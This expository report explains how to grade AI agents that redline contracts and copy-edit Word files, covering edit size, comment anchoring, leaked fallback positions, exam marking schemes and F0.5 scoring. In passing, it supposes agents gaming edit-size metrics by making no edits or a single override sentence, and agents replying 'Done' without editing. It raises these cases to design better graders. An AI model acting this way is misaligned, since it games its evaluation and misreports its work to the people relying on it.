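A grader can also ask lawyers whether an edit looks surgical. Ivo's *Contract Review Comparison* describes an April 2026 blind study of 19 contracts in which surgical redlining was one of five criteria, alongside issue spotting, formatting, judgment and comments. The participants included Claude for Word, running Opus 4.6, and a human lawyer with eight years' experience.

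| Participant | Average score out of 10 | Average time per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Human lawyer | 4.56 | about 32 minutes |
| Ivo | 4.52 | 2 minutes 45 seconds |
| Claude for Word | 3.50 | just under 5 minutes |

Ivo reports that its lead over Claude was largest on surgical redlining and judgment, but the write-up gives no scores for each criterion. It illustrates surgical redlining with an assignment clause, which governs when a party may transfer the contract to someone else. The original clause allowed a transfer without consent only in connection with a merger or a sale of the business. The playbook called for adding a right to transfer to affiliates, thirty days' written notice, and a restriction on transfers to direct competitors.

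The write-up doesn't label the three versions of this clause, but elsewhere its examples run in the order Ivo, Claude, lawyer. On that assumption, a word count gives this:

| Version | Words marked | Words changed | Additions made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo, two insertions | 42 | 42 | all three |
| Claude, exception deleted and replaced | 144 | 36 | notice, competitors |
| Lawyer, one insertion | 44 | 44 | notice, competitors |

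In its exception, Claude deleted 54 words, typed the same 54 words again and added 36 new ones at the end. Ivo's evaluation describes the exception as rewritten, but the 36 added words are the only change to the text. The marked text is four times as long as the changed text, so this is over-marking. A program that compared the two versions could have reduced the markup to a single insertion without altering the agreement. Claude also changed the fewest words of the three, partly because it left out the right to transfer to affiliates.

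The size of an edit also doesn't show how the lawyer's version differs in substance. The notice requirement and competitor restriction in that version bind only the customer, while those in the other two versions bind both sides. One-sided terms may suit the client better, but the customer is more likely to refuse them.

The overall ranking deserves less weight than the clause. In an April 29 press release, Ivo (2026) called the study "independent, third-party", but its chief executive said in the same release, "We designed this benchmark". Five days later, when it announced a new version of its product, Ivo (2026) cited the study and said it had outperformed the lawyer on surgical redlining and judgment. Blind scoring keeps the judges from favouring a name they know, but it doesn't affect who wrote the criteria or chose which examples to publish. Ivo had the playbooks built into its configuration,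 while Claude received them in a prompt, and the study tested only one such prompt.

The comparison also included only one human lawyer, so a gap of 0.04 points doesn't show whether Ivo's product matches lawyers in general. Opus 4.6 is now several releases old. But Ivo has published all the redlines and playbooks, so anyone could run the same word count on the full set to see whether the assignment clause is typical or just the best example for Ivo.

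### Why small edits are a poor target

The smallest possible edit is no edit, which is sometimes the right choice. In another of Ivo's examples, the contract was governed by the law of Wisconsin, where the other party was based, and this was acceptable under the playbook. Ivo's product left the clause alone. Claude replaced Wisconsin with Delaware, a small, precise edit that was unnecessary and used up some goodwill. The lawyer replaced the whole paragraph with one specifying California law and arbitration, although litigation was preferred under the playbook.

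An agent that makes no edits has usually missed something. If a benchmark rewarded small edits directly, an agent that returned Hadley's draft with "thirty days" unchanged would get full marks for edit size. A grader can prevent this by measuring an edit's size only after the edit has passed its substantive criterion.

Some changes require edits to more than one clause. Suppose Wexler's draft also lets the supplier suspend the service if an invoice is unpaid after forty-five days. Once Hadley extends the payment period to sixty days, the supplier could suspend her client's service before payment is due, so she has to change the suspension clause too. The grader should count the words in that second edit as needed. Otherwise a careful agent gets a worse score than one that leaves the contract inconsistent.

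Park and colleagues address a related problem by specifying what must stay the same in each task, such as the surrounding text or the number of paragraphs, without requiring the rest of the document to be identical. Their results also suggest that agents need the most encouragement with linked edits. All eight agents did worse on tasks that combined several edits than on single edits. The best agent's score fell from 87.5 to 84.4 percent, the weakest's from 47.3 to 29.2, and the average for three human participants from 85.2 to 69.4. These tasks involved Word features such as tables and charts, so the drop may differ for contract terms.

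A patchwork of small edits can also be harder to read than a replaced clause. If Hadley really wanted the reworded payment clause, the word-by-word version would look like this, with deletions in square brackets and insertions in braces:

```
Customer [-shall-] {+will+} pay [-each invoice within thirty (30)-]
{+all invoices no later than sixty (60)+} days [-of-] {+after+} receipt.
```

Wexler has to assemble the new sentence from seven pieces. It would be easier for him if the editor struck out the old sentence and inserted the new one whole, perhaps with a comment on what changed. This can save considerable reading time in a long clause that both sides have already revised. Graders should therefore allow a full replacement when only scattered words of the original remain.

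An agent under pressure to keep its edits short might also choose worse drafting. To change a payment period that appears in five clauses, it could add one sentence at the end of the contract that begins "Notwithstanding anything to the contrary" and sets the period to sixty days. That changes fewer words than correcting all five clauses, but anyone who later reads only one of those clauses will get the wrong period.

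Sometimes the whole form is wrong for the deal, as with the services agreement that GiantCo sends in RedlineBench's third scenario. Law Insider's *When to Correct and When to Start Over* introduces a guide to choosing between correcting a draft and replacing it. Its questions include whether the drafter has enough bargaining power to expect a fresh start, and whether the changes affect substance or only style. A grader can't answer either question by counting words. An agent that proposed a better form to a customer it couldn't risk annoying would make a commercial mistake, even if the new form was well drafted.

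### Letting code place the edits

Developers can reduce over-marking by instructing the model or by not having it produce the markup itself. An earlier version of Anthropic's *docx skill* instructed Claude to mark only the text that changes, because repeating unchanged text makes edits harder to review and looks unprofessional. Its example of a bad edit changed "30" to "60" in "The term is 30 days" by retyping the whole sentence, which marked ten words instead of two. A later version drops this rule and focuses on making sure Claude tracks every edit. It includes no explanation of whether newer models still needed the reminder.

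Microsoft's Legal Agent relies more on code, using the fixed algorithm mentioned earlier. According to Chauhan, the software first converts the Word file into a representation that preserves formatting, lists, tables and existing tracked changes. It also applies what Microsoft calls a deterministic resolution layer to the edits, which is code that always gives the same result for the same input and takes account of which author made each change. Microsoft says the design minimises unnecessary edits and reduces delay and cost, but it has not published measurements of edit size or described how the algorithm decides where an edit begins and ends.

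In principle, code can remove nearly all over-marking by comparing the old clause with the model's new one and marking only the differences. This would have reduced the marked words in Claude's assignment edit from 144 to 36. But code can't detect that changing "each invoice" to "all invoices" was needless, because both wordings are legitimate. When a benchmark tests an agent that uses such code, graders should therefore expect a good first ratio from almost any model and focus more on the second.

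Neither ratio shows whether the agent missed a clause it should have edited, because a missed clause adds no marked or changed words. Microsoft's *Legal Agent* documentation warns that the agent may miss relevant clauses or misapply the playbook in complex or lengthy documents.

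## How can a grader assess comments?

Hadley's tracked change shows Wexler that she wants sixty days, but not why. She needs a comment to explain her reason, and a grader can't assess it with the tests described so far. Lawyers use comments for several purposes, and each purpose needs its own test.

| Purpose | Example on the payment clause | What the grader should check |
|---|---|---|
| Explain an edit to the other side | "Sixty days is our standard payment term." | The reason is true, fits the edit and gives away nothing confidential |
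| Ask a question | "Does an emailed invoice count as received when you send it?" | The contract doesn't already answer it, and the recipient can |
| Warn a colleague | "Finance should confirm sixty days before we send this." | The warning is correct, and the file is staying inside the company |
| Answer an earlier comment | "No, we need the full sixty." | It is in the right thread, answers the point and matches the edits |

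An explanation has to add something the reader can't see in the markup. "Changed thirty to sixty" is accurate but useless, since Wexler can see the change. A false reason is worse. If the agent writes that the law requires sixty days when that is only a preference in the playbook, Hadley has misled the other side under her own name.

A comment warning a colleague can be appropriate in an internal draft but damaging in the copy sent to Wexler, so the task has to specify who will receive the file.

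### Five checks on one comment

A grader can check in turn whether the comment exists as a Word comment, whether it is anchored in the right place, whether its content is right, whether it suits the reader and, if it answers another comment, whether it is a reply in the correct thread. Code can check existence, threads and most of the anchoring. An LLM judge or a lawyer is usually needed to assess the content and whether it suits the reader.

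An agent can fail the existence check in several ways. It may give its reasons only in its chat reply, where Wexler won't see them. It may type "[Note: sixty days is our standard term]" into the clause, where the note would become part of the contract if nobody removed it before signing. It may add an entry to comments.xml without a marker in the main document, so Word doesn't show the comment. The comments file may also fail to parse, as one did in *Evolving Agent Interfaces*. Code should therefore find the comment in the file before a judge grades its wording.

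To assess a comment's content, the judge also needs to see the edit and the relevant playbook entry. Otherwise it would pass "Sixty days is our standard payment term" beside an edit that sets the term at forty-five.

Word stores a reply as a separate comment. A further file, commentsExtended.xml, records which comment it answers:

```xml
<!-- Wexler's question -->
<w15:commentEx w15:paraId="3A10F2C4" w15:done="0"/>
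<!-- Hadley's reply -->
<w15:commentEx w15:paraId="5B77E019" w15:paraIdParent="3A10F2C4" w15:done="0"/>
```

Each `paraId` identifies the last paragraph of a comment in comments.xml. Without the `paraIdParent` attribute, Hadley's answer appears as a new comment beside Wexler's.

A reply in the wrong thread can concede the wrong point. Suppose Wexler has left two comments on the payment clause, one asking whether forty-five days would do and the other asking to send invoices by email. If the agent means to accept email but puts "Agreed" under the question about forty-five days, it has conceded the payment period. The judge therefore has to see each reply together with the comment above it.

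The `done` attribute shows whether someone has marked a thread as resolved. Word displays resolved threads less prominently, so an agent that resolves Wexler's question without answering it makes the question easy to overlook. Park and colleagues check this attribute in WordEval, but their list of comment properties doesn't cover reply threads.

### How close is the anchor?

A simple measure of anchor accuracy compares the agent's anchor with one that a lawyer chose:

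```
anchor accuracy = words in both anchors ÷ words in either anchor
```

Suppose the lawyer who wrote the reference attached a comment to "thirty (30)" in Wexler's original payment clause, and the agent attaches the same comment to the whole sentence. The anchors share two words and together cover eleven, so the accuracy is 2 ÷ 11, or 0.18. The table compares other anchors, including one on the same two words in a termination clause that requires thirty days' notice.

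| Agent's anchor | Words in both | Words in either | Accuracy | Can Wexler use the comment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thirty (30)" | 2 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| "thirty (30) days" | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | yes |
| Whole sentence | 2 | 11 | 0.18 | yes |
| "days of receipt" | 0 | 5 | 0 | yes |
| "thirty (30)" in the termination clause | 0 | 4 | 0 | no |

The anchor on the whole sentence scores badly, but Wexler would find the number in a second or two. The anchor in the termination clause is as narrow as the reference, but he might conclude from it that Hadley wants sixty days' notice. It scores zero, and so does "days of receipt", which is in the right sentence, so no pass mark on this scale can separate the harmless anchors from the useless one. Checking whether an anchor is in the same clause as the reference gives the right result in every row. The grader can then use the overlap to compare anchors within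 a clause.

The width of a comment's anchor matters more in a long clause. If a 200-word indemnity has four cross-references and Hadley anchors the comment "This should refer to section 9" to the whole clause, Wexler has to work out which cross-reference Hadley means. The same anchor does no harm if the comment identifies which reference is wrong.

The grader has to compare the positions of the anchored words as well as the words, or the comment in the termination clause will get a perfect score. It also needs the marked-up text, because if the agent strikes out a whole clause and comments on it, the anchor isn't in the accept-all text. Once Hadley has replaced the number, a comment on the deleted "thirty (30)" and one on the inserted "sixty (60)" are side by side, but their anchors share no words, so they score zero. The grader can solve this by treating a deletion and the insertion next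 to it as one place.

Agents can also attach a comment to the wrong occurrence of a repeated phrase if their tools place comments by searching for text. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) describes a Word add-in designed to prevent this. The model must quote the passage it is commenting on, and the software discards the comment if the quotation isn't in the document. If the quotation occurs more than once, the software widens the context to the sentence, then the paragraph, and so on until it is unique. A grader could run the same checks, but they only show that a comment is attached to one identifiable passage, which may still be the wrong one.

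Lou and colleagues also had 22 students revise essays, sometimes with anchored comments and sometimes with feedback in a chat window. When working on grammar, word choice and style, the students changed 6.8 percent of the text with anchored comments and 22.5 percent with chat. When they worked on argument and structure, the difference was not significant. The chat window made it easy to paste in a whole rewritten essay, as one student described doing, so the result is not due only to where the feedback appeared. The study compared anchored feedback with unanchored feedback, so it also doesn't show how precise an anchor needs to be.

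### Comments for the wrong reader

The published examples from Ivo's blind study include an output with a required comment, another output without it, and a comment that the other side should never see.

The required comment concerns an indemnity clause in a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The client refuses indemnities at that stage, and its playbook supplies a 62-word comment explaining this to the counterparty. Ivo's product attached that comment word for word to the indemnity clause. Claude for Word made the correct revision but left out the comment.

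Comments are among the easiest to grade when the playbook sets both their wording and the clause they belong to. Code can search for the text and check that it is anchored to the right clause. If the wording is only a suggestion, an LLM judge is fairer, because a text comparison would fail a good paraphrase.

The problematic comment is on the opening paragraph of an NDA. It quotes the client's strong preference for mutual NDAs, describes when the playbook requires escalation, and concludes that a one-way NDA in which only the client discloses information appears acceptable. The evaluation praises the author's understanding of the playbook but adds that someone would have to go through all the comments and delete the internal ones. Ivo doesn't say who wrote the comment. If the examples follow their usual order, the human lawyer wrote it and may have meant it for a colleague.

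In that case the leak might have done little harm, because an NDA that protects only the client's information already favours the client. A leak would be expensive on Hadley's liability cap. If she asks for twenty-four months' fees and the agent attaches "Twelve months is our fallback" to the clause, Wexler has no reason to offer more than twelve. With fees of $10,000 a month, the cap would fall from the $240,000 she asked for to $120,000. Hadley can delete the comment from the next draft, but Wexler will still know her limit, and he may remember it the next time he negotiates with her client.

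The usual ways of tidying a file don't prevent this. Accepting every tracked change leaves the comments in place, and resolving a comment leaves its text in the file.

A search for the word "playbook" would catch Ivo's example but miss "We could live with twelve." A search for any wording from the playbook would flag the approved indemnity comment, which also comes from the playbook. It would be better to give an LLM judge each comment, along with the confidential parts of the playbook, and ask whether the counterparty could learn a fallback position or an escalation rule from the comment. The task can also ask for a separate internal issues list, as Harvey's contract tasks do, so that the agent has a safer place for such notes.

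### Lessons from peer review and code review

Very little published work scores the comments in Word files. micro1 describes five rubric dimensions for RedlineBench, none of which is about comments, and Ivo published no separate score for comments. The closest research is on scientific peer review and software.

*Peer Reviewing Revisited* (2019) splits the reviews of 35 articles into single comments and records which part of the article each one addresses. *ARIES* (2023) links reviewers' comments to the edits authors made in response. Only 43 percent of the comments matched edits in the text, averaging 2.1 edits each. Authors addressed another 28 percent only in their replies to the reviewers. A grader therefore shouldn't assume that every comment from Wexler requires an edit, because a question may need only an answer.

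The opposite problem is a reply that promises an edit nobody made. *Metag* (Sundar, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 575 reviewer concerns that authors appeared to have responded to with a revision. Two people looked for the matching edits, and for 59 of the concerns neither found any. If Hadley's agent replies "Done" to a comment, the grader has to check the tracked changes as well as the thread.

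The two annotators chose exactly the same edits only 37 percent of the time. Their average overlap was 50.1 percent, calculated with the anchor accuracy formula but counting edits instead of words. Their task was harder than placing a comment on a contract, because each paper had more than 900 candidate edits on average. Even so, their disagreement is a reason not to treat one lawyer's anchor as the only correct one.

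The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 54 percent of the linked edits in the test set, and 27 percent of the edits it chose were correct. The reference included only edits that both annotators chose, so some of the model's apparent errors may be edits that one annotator chose.

Code review offers the most useful procedure for matching comments. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collects comments on 200 pull requests, which are proposed changes to software. An agent's comment is in the right place if the lines it refers to overlap with those of a reference comment. An LLM then checks whether the two comments raise the same concern. *AACR-Bench Harbor*, a packaged version of the benchmark, matches comments by file, by old or new version of the code, by line, and then by meaning.

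In a contract, the equivalent stages would be the document, the side (deleted or inserted text), the clause and the meaning. Requiring the side to match would be too strict, because a comment that explains a replacement can reasonably be on either the old words or the new ones. The overlap rule works well. A comment on the whole payment sentence overlaps with "thirty (30)" and goes on to the test of meaning, while a comment in the termination clause doesn't.

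### Missed and surplus comments

Matching also shows which comments are missing and which are extra. Recall is the share of the expected comments that the agent made, and precision is the share of the agent's comments that were expected. Suppose a lawyer's reference for Hadley's draft has five comments and the agent writes eight. If four match, recall is 80 percent and precision is 50 percent. Each reference comment should count only once, or an agent could improve its precision by repeating a good comment on several clauses.

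Benchmarks often combine precision and recall into a single F1 score, which can hide large differences in how much work the reader has to do. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet both as an agent that could explore the code and with a separate prompt for each part of the change. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

| Setup | Recall | Precision | F1 | Comments on 200 pull requests | Comments per match |
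|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10.1% | 39.9% | 16.1% | about 380 | 2.5 |
| Separate prompts | 42.9% | 8.7% | 14.5% | about 7,400 | 11.5 |

The F1 scores are close, but separate prompts would give reviewers almost twenty times as many comments to read. The model is several releases old, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents, but F1 would hide the same difference in newer ones. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), a case study of software that extracts passages from contracts for a person to inspect, also uses separate measures for the relevant passages the software finds and the candidates the person has to check.

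An agent can't comment on a problem it hasn't noticed. *ContractScrub*, a benchmark of final contract review, tests whether models find errors such as misused defined terms and incorrect references in contracts written by experienced lawyers. Only one model had an average recall above 60 percent, according to the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The benchmark doesn't test where models put comments, but low recall in finding errors would also limit an agent's recall when it is asked to comment on them.

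Surplus comments, which match nothing in the reference, are harder to judge because the reference may be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues started with 391 comments from the original human reviews. They had six models propose more, and 80 software engineers checked the proposals. The final list had 1,505 valid comments, so about three quarters of them would have counted as surplus under the original list. Only 11 came from three or more models. A lawyer should therefore review an agent's surplus comments before the grader counts them as errors.

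A firm could also use its past work to decide which comments to expect. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) proposes learning a reusable rubric from experts' comments on earlier drafts. Lawyers would first need to separate internal notes from comments to the other side, or the rubric might reward comments that reveal a fallback position.

Precision also gives every surplus comment the same weight. Wexler can skip "Changed thirty to sixty" in seconds, but he may have to ask his client before answering an unnecessary question, which could delay the next turn. A leaked fallback takes him hardly any time and harms only Hadley's side. It makes sense to report the three kinds separately.

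The total length of the comments matters too. The attorneys in RedlineBench made about 30 redlines per task, and the anchored comments in Lou and colleagues' study averaged 29 words. A comment of that length on every redline would give Wexler roughly 850 extra words to read. Many edits need no explanation, and one comment can cover several related edits. If Hadley changes the payment period and the suspension period for the same reason and explains both in one comment, a grader that expects one comment per edit would wrongly report a missing comment.

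## How is copy-editing marked?

A copy-editor works on the author's behalf, so the best edit is usually one the author would have made after noticing the problem. Hadley can double Wexler's payment period because her client wants longer to pay, but an editor who made the same change in a chapter would be at fault, even if sixty days were the better policy. In *Professional Editorial Standards 2024* (2024), Editors Canada expects editors to preserve the intended meaning, keep the voice, tone and register consistent, and introduce no errors of their own. An editor who can't settle a point from the text asks the author in a query, which in Word is a comment.

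This invented sentence from a hospital report calls for all of these skills:

```
The audit show that 40 of the 120 patients (30%) was readmitted within a month.
```

The editor should change "show" to "shows" and "was" to "were". She should leave "within a month", because "within thirty days" is no better and may not be what the audit measured. Forty of 120 is 33 percent, not 30, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but the text doesn't show which. She should leave all three and write a query.

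Most editors would agree on how to edit this sentence, so the edit is easier to grade than a change to a liability cap. Editors' associations also have marking schemes for copy-editing, though they wrote them for people.

### What examiners count

The Institute of Professional Editors (IPEd) accredits editors in Australia and New Zealand. In its guide to the accreditation exam, IPEd (2026) says that candidates edit an extract of about 1,200 words in Word, using Track Changes for edits and comments for queries. They have 20 minutes to read and 75 minutes to work. They also fill in a style sheet, which lists their decisions on matters such as spelling and capital letters.

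| What the candidate does | Marks |
|---|---|
| Makes a correct edit | +1 |
| Correctly leaves text as it is, following the style sheet | +1 |
| Creates an error, changes the meaning without a query, or breaks a rule in the style sheet | −1 |
| Makes a change that could be right or wrong, such as some commas | 0 |
| Misses an error | 0 |
| Writes a query | up to 2, for at most ten queries |

The edits are worth 160 marks, the queries 20 and the style sheet 20. Candidates need at least 65 percent on each and 80 percent on the whole exam, which also has two parts on language and professional knowledge.

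Under these rules, good edits can make up for bad ones. A candidate who makes 130 correct edits and introduces 26 new errors gets 104 marks, exactly the 65 percent minimum for the edited extract. That candidate has added an error every 46 words, which no publisher would accept. The candidate would need very high marks elsewhere to reach 80 percent overall, but a benchmark that used only this part of the scheme could give a respectable score to an editor who adds far too many errors.

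Editors Canada is stricter about over-editing. Its *Start preparing* warns candidates in the copy-editing exam that they may lose marks for stylistic or structural edits, because these belong to other stages of the work, but it doesn't say how many. The association sells a preparation guide with an answer key, a marking sheet, and one passing and one failing script.

According to Editors Canada's *Certification Procedures* (2021), the answer key gives expected answers and acceptable variations. Two people mark each paper independently, and a third decides if they disagree on whether it passes. The pass mark is around 80 percent, but an analyst recommends the exact figure after reviewing the marked papers.

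Only 44 percent of candidates passed Editors Canada's copy-editing exam in 2017, according to its *General information*, although the association recommends five years' experience before attempting it. The association says the exam identifies excellent editors and that failing it doesn't show incompetence. A model that scored 75 percent on such a paper would fail, but so did more than half of the human candidates.

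Britain's Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP) avoids marking edited text by using multiple choice for its basic test. In CIEP's *More about editorial tests* (2015), Gerard Hill, then its director of mentoring and tests, explains that most editorial problems have more than one solution, so marking takes a lot of work and is hard to make objective. He looked for software that could mark free text but found none for sale, because the task was "hideously difficult". He also commissioned a program that might eventually mark edited text.

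CIEP's current test for members takes an hour, has a pass mark of 75 percent and gives the result immediately. Members can use it to support applications for higher grades of membership. Candidates don't return a marked-up document, so there are no tracked changes to mark and no deductions for needless edits or poor queries.

Companies that hire editors can be less forgiving than the associations. Wordy, a commercial editing service, requires candidates to correct at least 90 percent of the errors in its test (36 errors). Missing certain errors, such as "principle" for "principal", counts double. Up to about three sensible extra changes make no difference, but a single plainly wrong change fails the candidate.

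Many editors would recognise the reasoning behind that last rule. *The Editor's Toughest Challenge* (2015), published on CMOS Shop Talk, a site run by the publishers of the *Chicago Manual of Style*, rates errors that the editor introduces as worse than errors the editor misses. A missed error leaves the author no worse off, whereas an introduced one damages a sentence that was right.

The pass marks are conventions. Editors Canada notes in its standards that people have proposed acceptable rates for catching errors, but that research doesn't yet support them. A benchmark should therefore report errors corrected and errors introduced separately, so that a publisher and a student can each decide what is good enough.

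### Tracking and names in the exam

Both associations that collect edited Word files rely on the markup to see what a candidate did. IPEd's *How to use the 2024 exam documents* (2024) warns that markers won't see edits made with Track Changes off. Editors Canada's *Stylistic Editing Test Preparation Guide* (2017) says markers may not notice them. A candidate will probably get no credit for an untracked correction, but may also avoid a deduction for an untracked error unless someone runs the reject-all test.

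Candidates who can't use Track Changes properly can fail for that alone. *Taking a Copyediting Test?*, written by an editor, describes tests in which the tracked changes left text that no longer made sense, and says this usually means an automatic fail. It advises candidates to check the document with the markup hidden before they submit it. An agent can do the same by reading the text with all its changes accepted.

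IPEd also sets the user name in Word to "Ed." or "Author", and its assessors never learn whose paper they are marking. A benchmark could likewise give every agent the same neutral user name, so that judges couldn't recognise a product from the name on its tracked changes.

### How software scores corrections

Researchers who build grammar-correction systems need to score thousands of sentences, so they compare a system's edits with those of a human annotator. An edit matches if it changes the same words in the same way. The program then calculates precision and recall, as for comments but counting edits, and combines them in a score called F0.5:

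```
F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)
```

Suppose a page has ten errors, and an agent fixes eight of them but also makes four needless changes. Eight of its twelve edits match the needed corrections.

```
precision = 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67
recall    = 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80
F0.5      = 1.25 × 0.67 × 0.80 ÷ (0.25 × 0.67 + 0.80) = 0.69
```

Without the needless changes, precision would be 1 and F0.5 would be 0.95. The 0.5 gives precision more weight than recall. Starting from 0.95, missing one more error lowers the score to 0.92, while making one needless change lowers it to 0.87. This weighting suits a tool whose users will stop trusting it if it keeps changing good sentences.

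The difficult step is deciding where one edit ends and the next begins. Suppose a system changes "The patients was give a leaflet" to "The patients were given a leaflet". A word-by-word comparison produces two edits, "was" to "were" and "give" to "given". If the annotator recorded a single edit from "was give" to "were given", neither of the system's edits matches it exactly, although the two corrected sentences are identical.

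MaxMatch, which Daniel Dahlmeier and Hwee Tou Ng introduced in 2012, solves this by grouping the system's changes in whichever way matches the most reference edits. Here it would join the two changes and count one match. But the grouping always favors the system, so MaxMatch can also combine several bad changes into one and make the score slightly too high.

ERRANT, published by Christopher Bryant, Mariano Felice and Ted Briscoe in 2017, uses the same rules to extract edits from the system's sentence and the reference sentence. It aligns the words using features such as dictionary form and part of speech, then groups neighbouring changes that belong together. It also labels each edit by type, such as verb agreement or punctuation, so a developer can see, for example, that a system corrects verb agreement well but punctuation badly.

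### When a good edit counts as wrong

The obvious way to correct "Patients discussed about the treatment" is to delete "about", but changing "discussed" to "talked" also works. If the reference has only the deletion, the software counts the second correction as one missed error and one needless change, so an agent that makes it scores worse than one that leaves the mistake alone.

The table applies both IPEd's rules for edits and F0.5 to a page with ten errors. It omits the marks IPEd gives for correctly leaving text unchanged.

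| What the agent does | Marks under IPEd's rules | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes eight errors and changes nothing else | 8 | 0.95 |
| Fixes eight and makes four harmless changes | 8 | 0.69 |
| Fixes eight and introduces four new errors | 4 | 0.69 |
| Fixes five and changes nothing else | 5 | 0.83 |
| Fixes all ten, three of them in ways the reference lacks | 10 | 0.70 |

The agent that fixed every error scores lower on F0.5 than the one that missed half of them. Four harmless changes also lower the score as much as four new errors, although the harmless changes would mildly annoy an author and the new errors might force the author to publish a correction.

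More references help, and scoring programs usually compare each sentence with the reference that gives the best score. But the number of correct versions grows quickly with the number of errors. A sentence with three errors, each with two reasonable fixes, has eight correct versions. Two annotators supply at most two of them, so an agent that fixes one error as the first annotator did and another as the second did still loses points.

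The exam boards handle this more sensibly by allowing alternatives for each error instead of for each whole sentence. IPEd's assessors also follow a marking guide that recognises more than one solution. A benchmark could do the same by listing acceptable fixes for each error and sending any unlisted edit to an editor or an LLM judge to decide whether it improves the text, makes no real difference or does harm. As the list grew over time, fewer edits would need a decision.

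### Minimal correction or fluent rewriting?

The same scoring problem underlies a long dispute about what a correction system should do. One side wants the fewest changes that make a sentence grammatical. This keeps the author's voice, gives a learner a clear lesson and makes it easier for annotators to agree. In 2016 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues argued that systems should aim for fluency instead, because a sentence can be grammatical and still sound wrong to a native speaker. Researchers then built test sets in which the references are natural rewrites.

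A copy-editor could minimally correct "The reason of the delay is because the staff was few" to "The reason for the delay is that the staff were few", which is correct but stiff, or rewrite it more fluently as "The delay was due to a shortage of staff." The fluent version seems to make many unnecessary edits when scored against the minimal one, and the minimal version seems incomplete when scored against the fluent one. Neither score shows which version the author would prefer.

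Professional editors settle the question by first agreeing on the type of edit. Editors Canada has separate exams for copy editing, where candidates correct grammar and usage, and stylistic editing, where they may have to rewrite sentences to remove ambiguity and cut wordiness. The fluent version of the sentence about staff could therefore earn marks in the stylistic exam but lose them in the copy-editing exam.

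A benchmark has to make the same choice in its instructions. An agent that rewrites a report has followed the instruction "Improve this report", but not "Correct errors only, and keep the author's wording". If the instructions are vague and the reference edits are minimal, an agent may score low because it interpreted the task in a reasonable but different way.

### Do language models correct too much?

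Among editors, over-correction is mainly a beginner's mistake. CMOS Shop Talk attributes it to inexperienced editors who are eager to mark the page and don't yet know the exceptions to the rules. *Taking a Copyediting Test?* attributes it to personal taste, or to a failure to understand how a copy-edit differs from heavier editing.

Language models have shown the same tendency. When Tao Fang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on grammar correction in 2023, it found errors well and wrote fluent sentences, but it often went beyond the minimal edits that the benchmarks expected. Its precision was low partly because of the references, for the reasons above, and partly because it did over-correct. The model is now several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to how often a current agent rewrites a good sentence.

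This would be easy to measure in a current agent. The grader gives the agent pages that careful editors have already checked, asks it to correct only errors, and counts its changes per thousand words. F0.5 is no use here because no edit can match the reference when a page has no errors, so an agent scores zero whether it makes one needless change or fifty.

Even on ordinary pages, F0.5 depends heavily on how many errors the text had to begin with. An agent that always fixes 80 percent of the errors and makes four needless changes per page will score higher on pages that started with more errors.

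| Errors on the page | Errors fixed | Needless changes | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 32 | 4 | 0.87 |

The agent behaves the same way throughout, but looks far better on the page with the most errors. Many grammar-correction benchmarks use essays by people learning English, which have many errors. IPEd's extract is also dense, with more than 160 available marks in about 1,200 words, though some are for leaving text alone. A good score on either doesn't show that an agent can be trusted with a nearly finished book, where most sentences need no changes.

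Exams can test whether candidates know when not to edit. In the language part of IPEd's exam, a sentence may have no errors, in which case the candidate must click "OK" instead of editing it. According to IPEd's *Sample exam documents*, candidates can also gain marks in the Word extract for leaving text as it is. The page offers sample extracts with marked-up answers and sample queries, but IPEd restricts them to candidates' private use, so building a benchmark from them would require its permission.

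### Using these scores on a Word file

MaxMatch and ERRANT compare plain text, so a grader can use them on a Word document by extracting its text with all changes rejected and again with all changes accepted. This method works if the draft arrived without tracked changes and the agent passed the reject-all test. The grader shouldn't treat each tracked change as one edit, because an agent that retyped the whole hospital sentence to fix two verbs would then get no credit for either.

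The scores compare only plain text, so they ignore whether changes were tracked and who made them. The programs also work sentence by sentence, while Editors Canada expects copy-editors to make terms, tables, captions and cross-references consistent throughout a document. For example, "per cent" on page 3 and "percent" on page 90 are both correct spellings, but an editor has to read both pages to see that one must change.

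A style sheet makes this kind of consistency easier to grade. IPEd lets candidates choose their own style where the brief allows it, then marks their edits against their style sheets. A benchmark can ask an agent for a style sheet too. If the agent records "percent", a script can search for "per cent" in the text with all changes accepted. The grader can then catch the agent breaking its own rule, even if its chosen spelling differs from the reference.

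The most serious gap is in how queries are scored. If an agent changes "30%" to "33%" in the hospital sentence and the reference does the same, F0.5 counts the guess as a correct edit. If an agent leaves the number and asks the author, F0.5 counts a missed error. IPEd would deduct a mark from the first agent for changing the meaning without a query, and could give the second two marks for asking.

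Those two marks, for content and expression, are easy to apply here. "40 of 120 is 33%, not 30%. Is the percentage wrong, or one of the patient numbers?" gives the author a specific question to answer, while "Please check" only signals that there is a problem. Under Editors Canada's standards, queries should be clear, tactful, succinct and actionable, and should suggest a solution where possible.

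The grader also has to check whether the agent needed to ask. IPEd's assessors report that weaker candidates fail to query things they should, and query things they could have settled with a dictionary or their own judgment. IPEd doesn't deduct marks for extra queries, because writing them already takes up a candidate's time. But an agent can write sixty queries in a minute, so a benchmark needs to penalize questions the agent could have answered itself.

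## How should the checks be combined, and how far can the score be trusted?

Nobody has set a standard for combining these checks. The grader below combines parts that benchmarks and tools already use separately.

| Step | What the grader does | What a failure costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the file | Opens the returned file in Word and reads its text, revisions and comments | The task |
| 2. Undo the agent's changes | Rejects the agent's new revisions and compares the result with the input, including old markup | The task, if the difference matters |
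| 3. Check the names | Confirms that each new revision has the right author and a plausible date | The task if the name belongs to the other side, otherwise points |
| 4. Measure the edits | Counts the marked and changed words in each edit | Points, but only on edits that pass step 5 |
| 5. Judge the edits | Gives LLM judges the marked-up clauses, the playbook and the rubric | Points, or the task for a few essential criteria |
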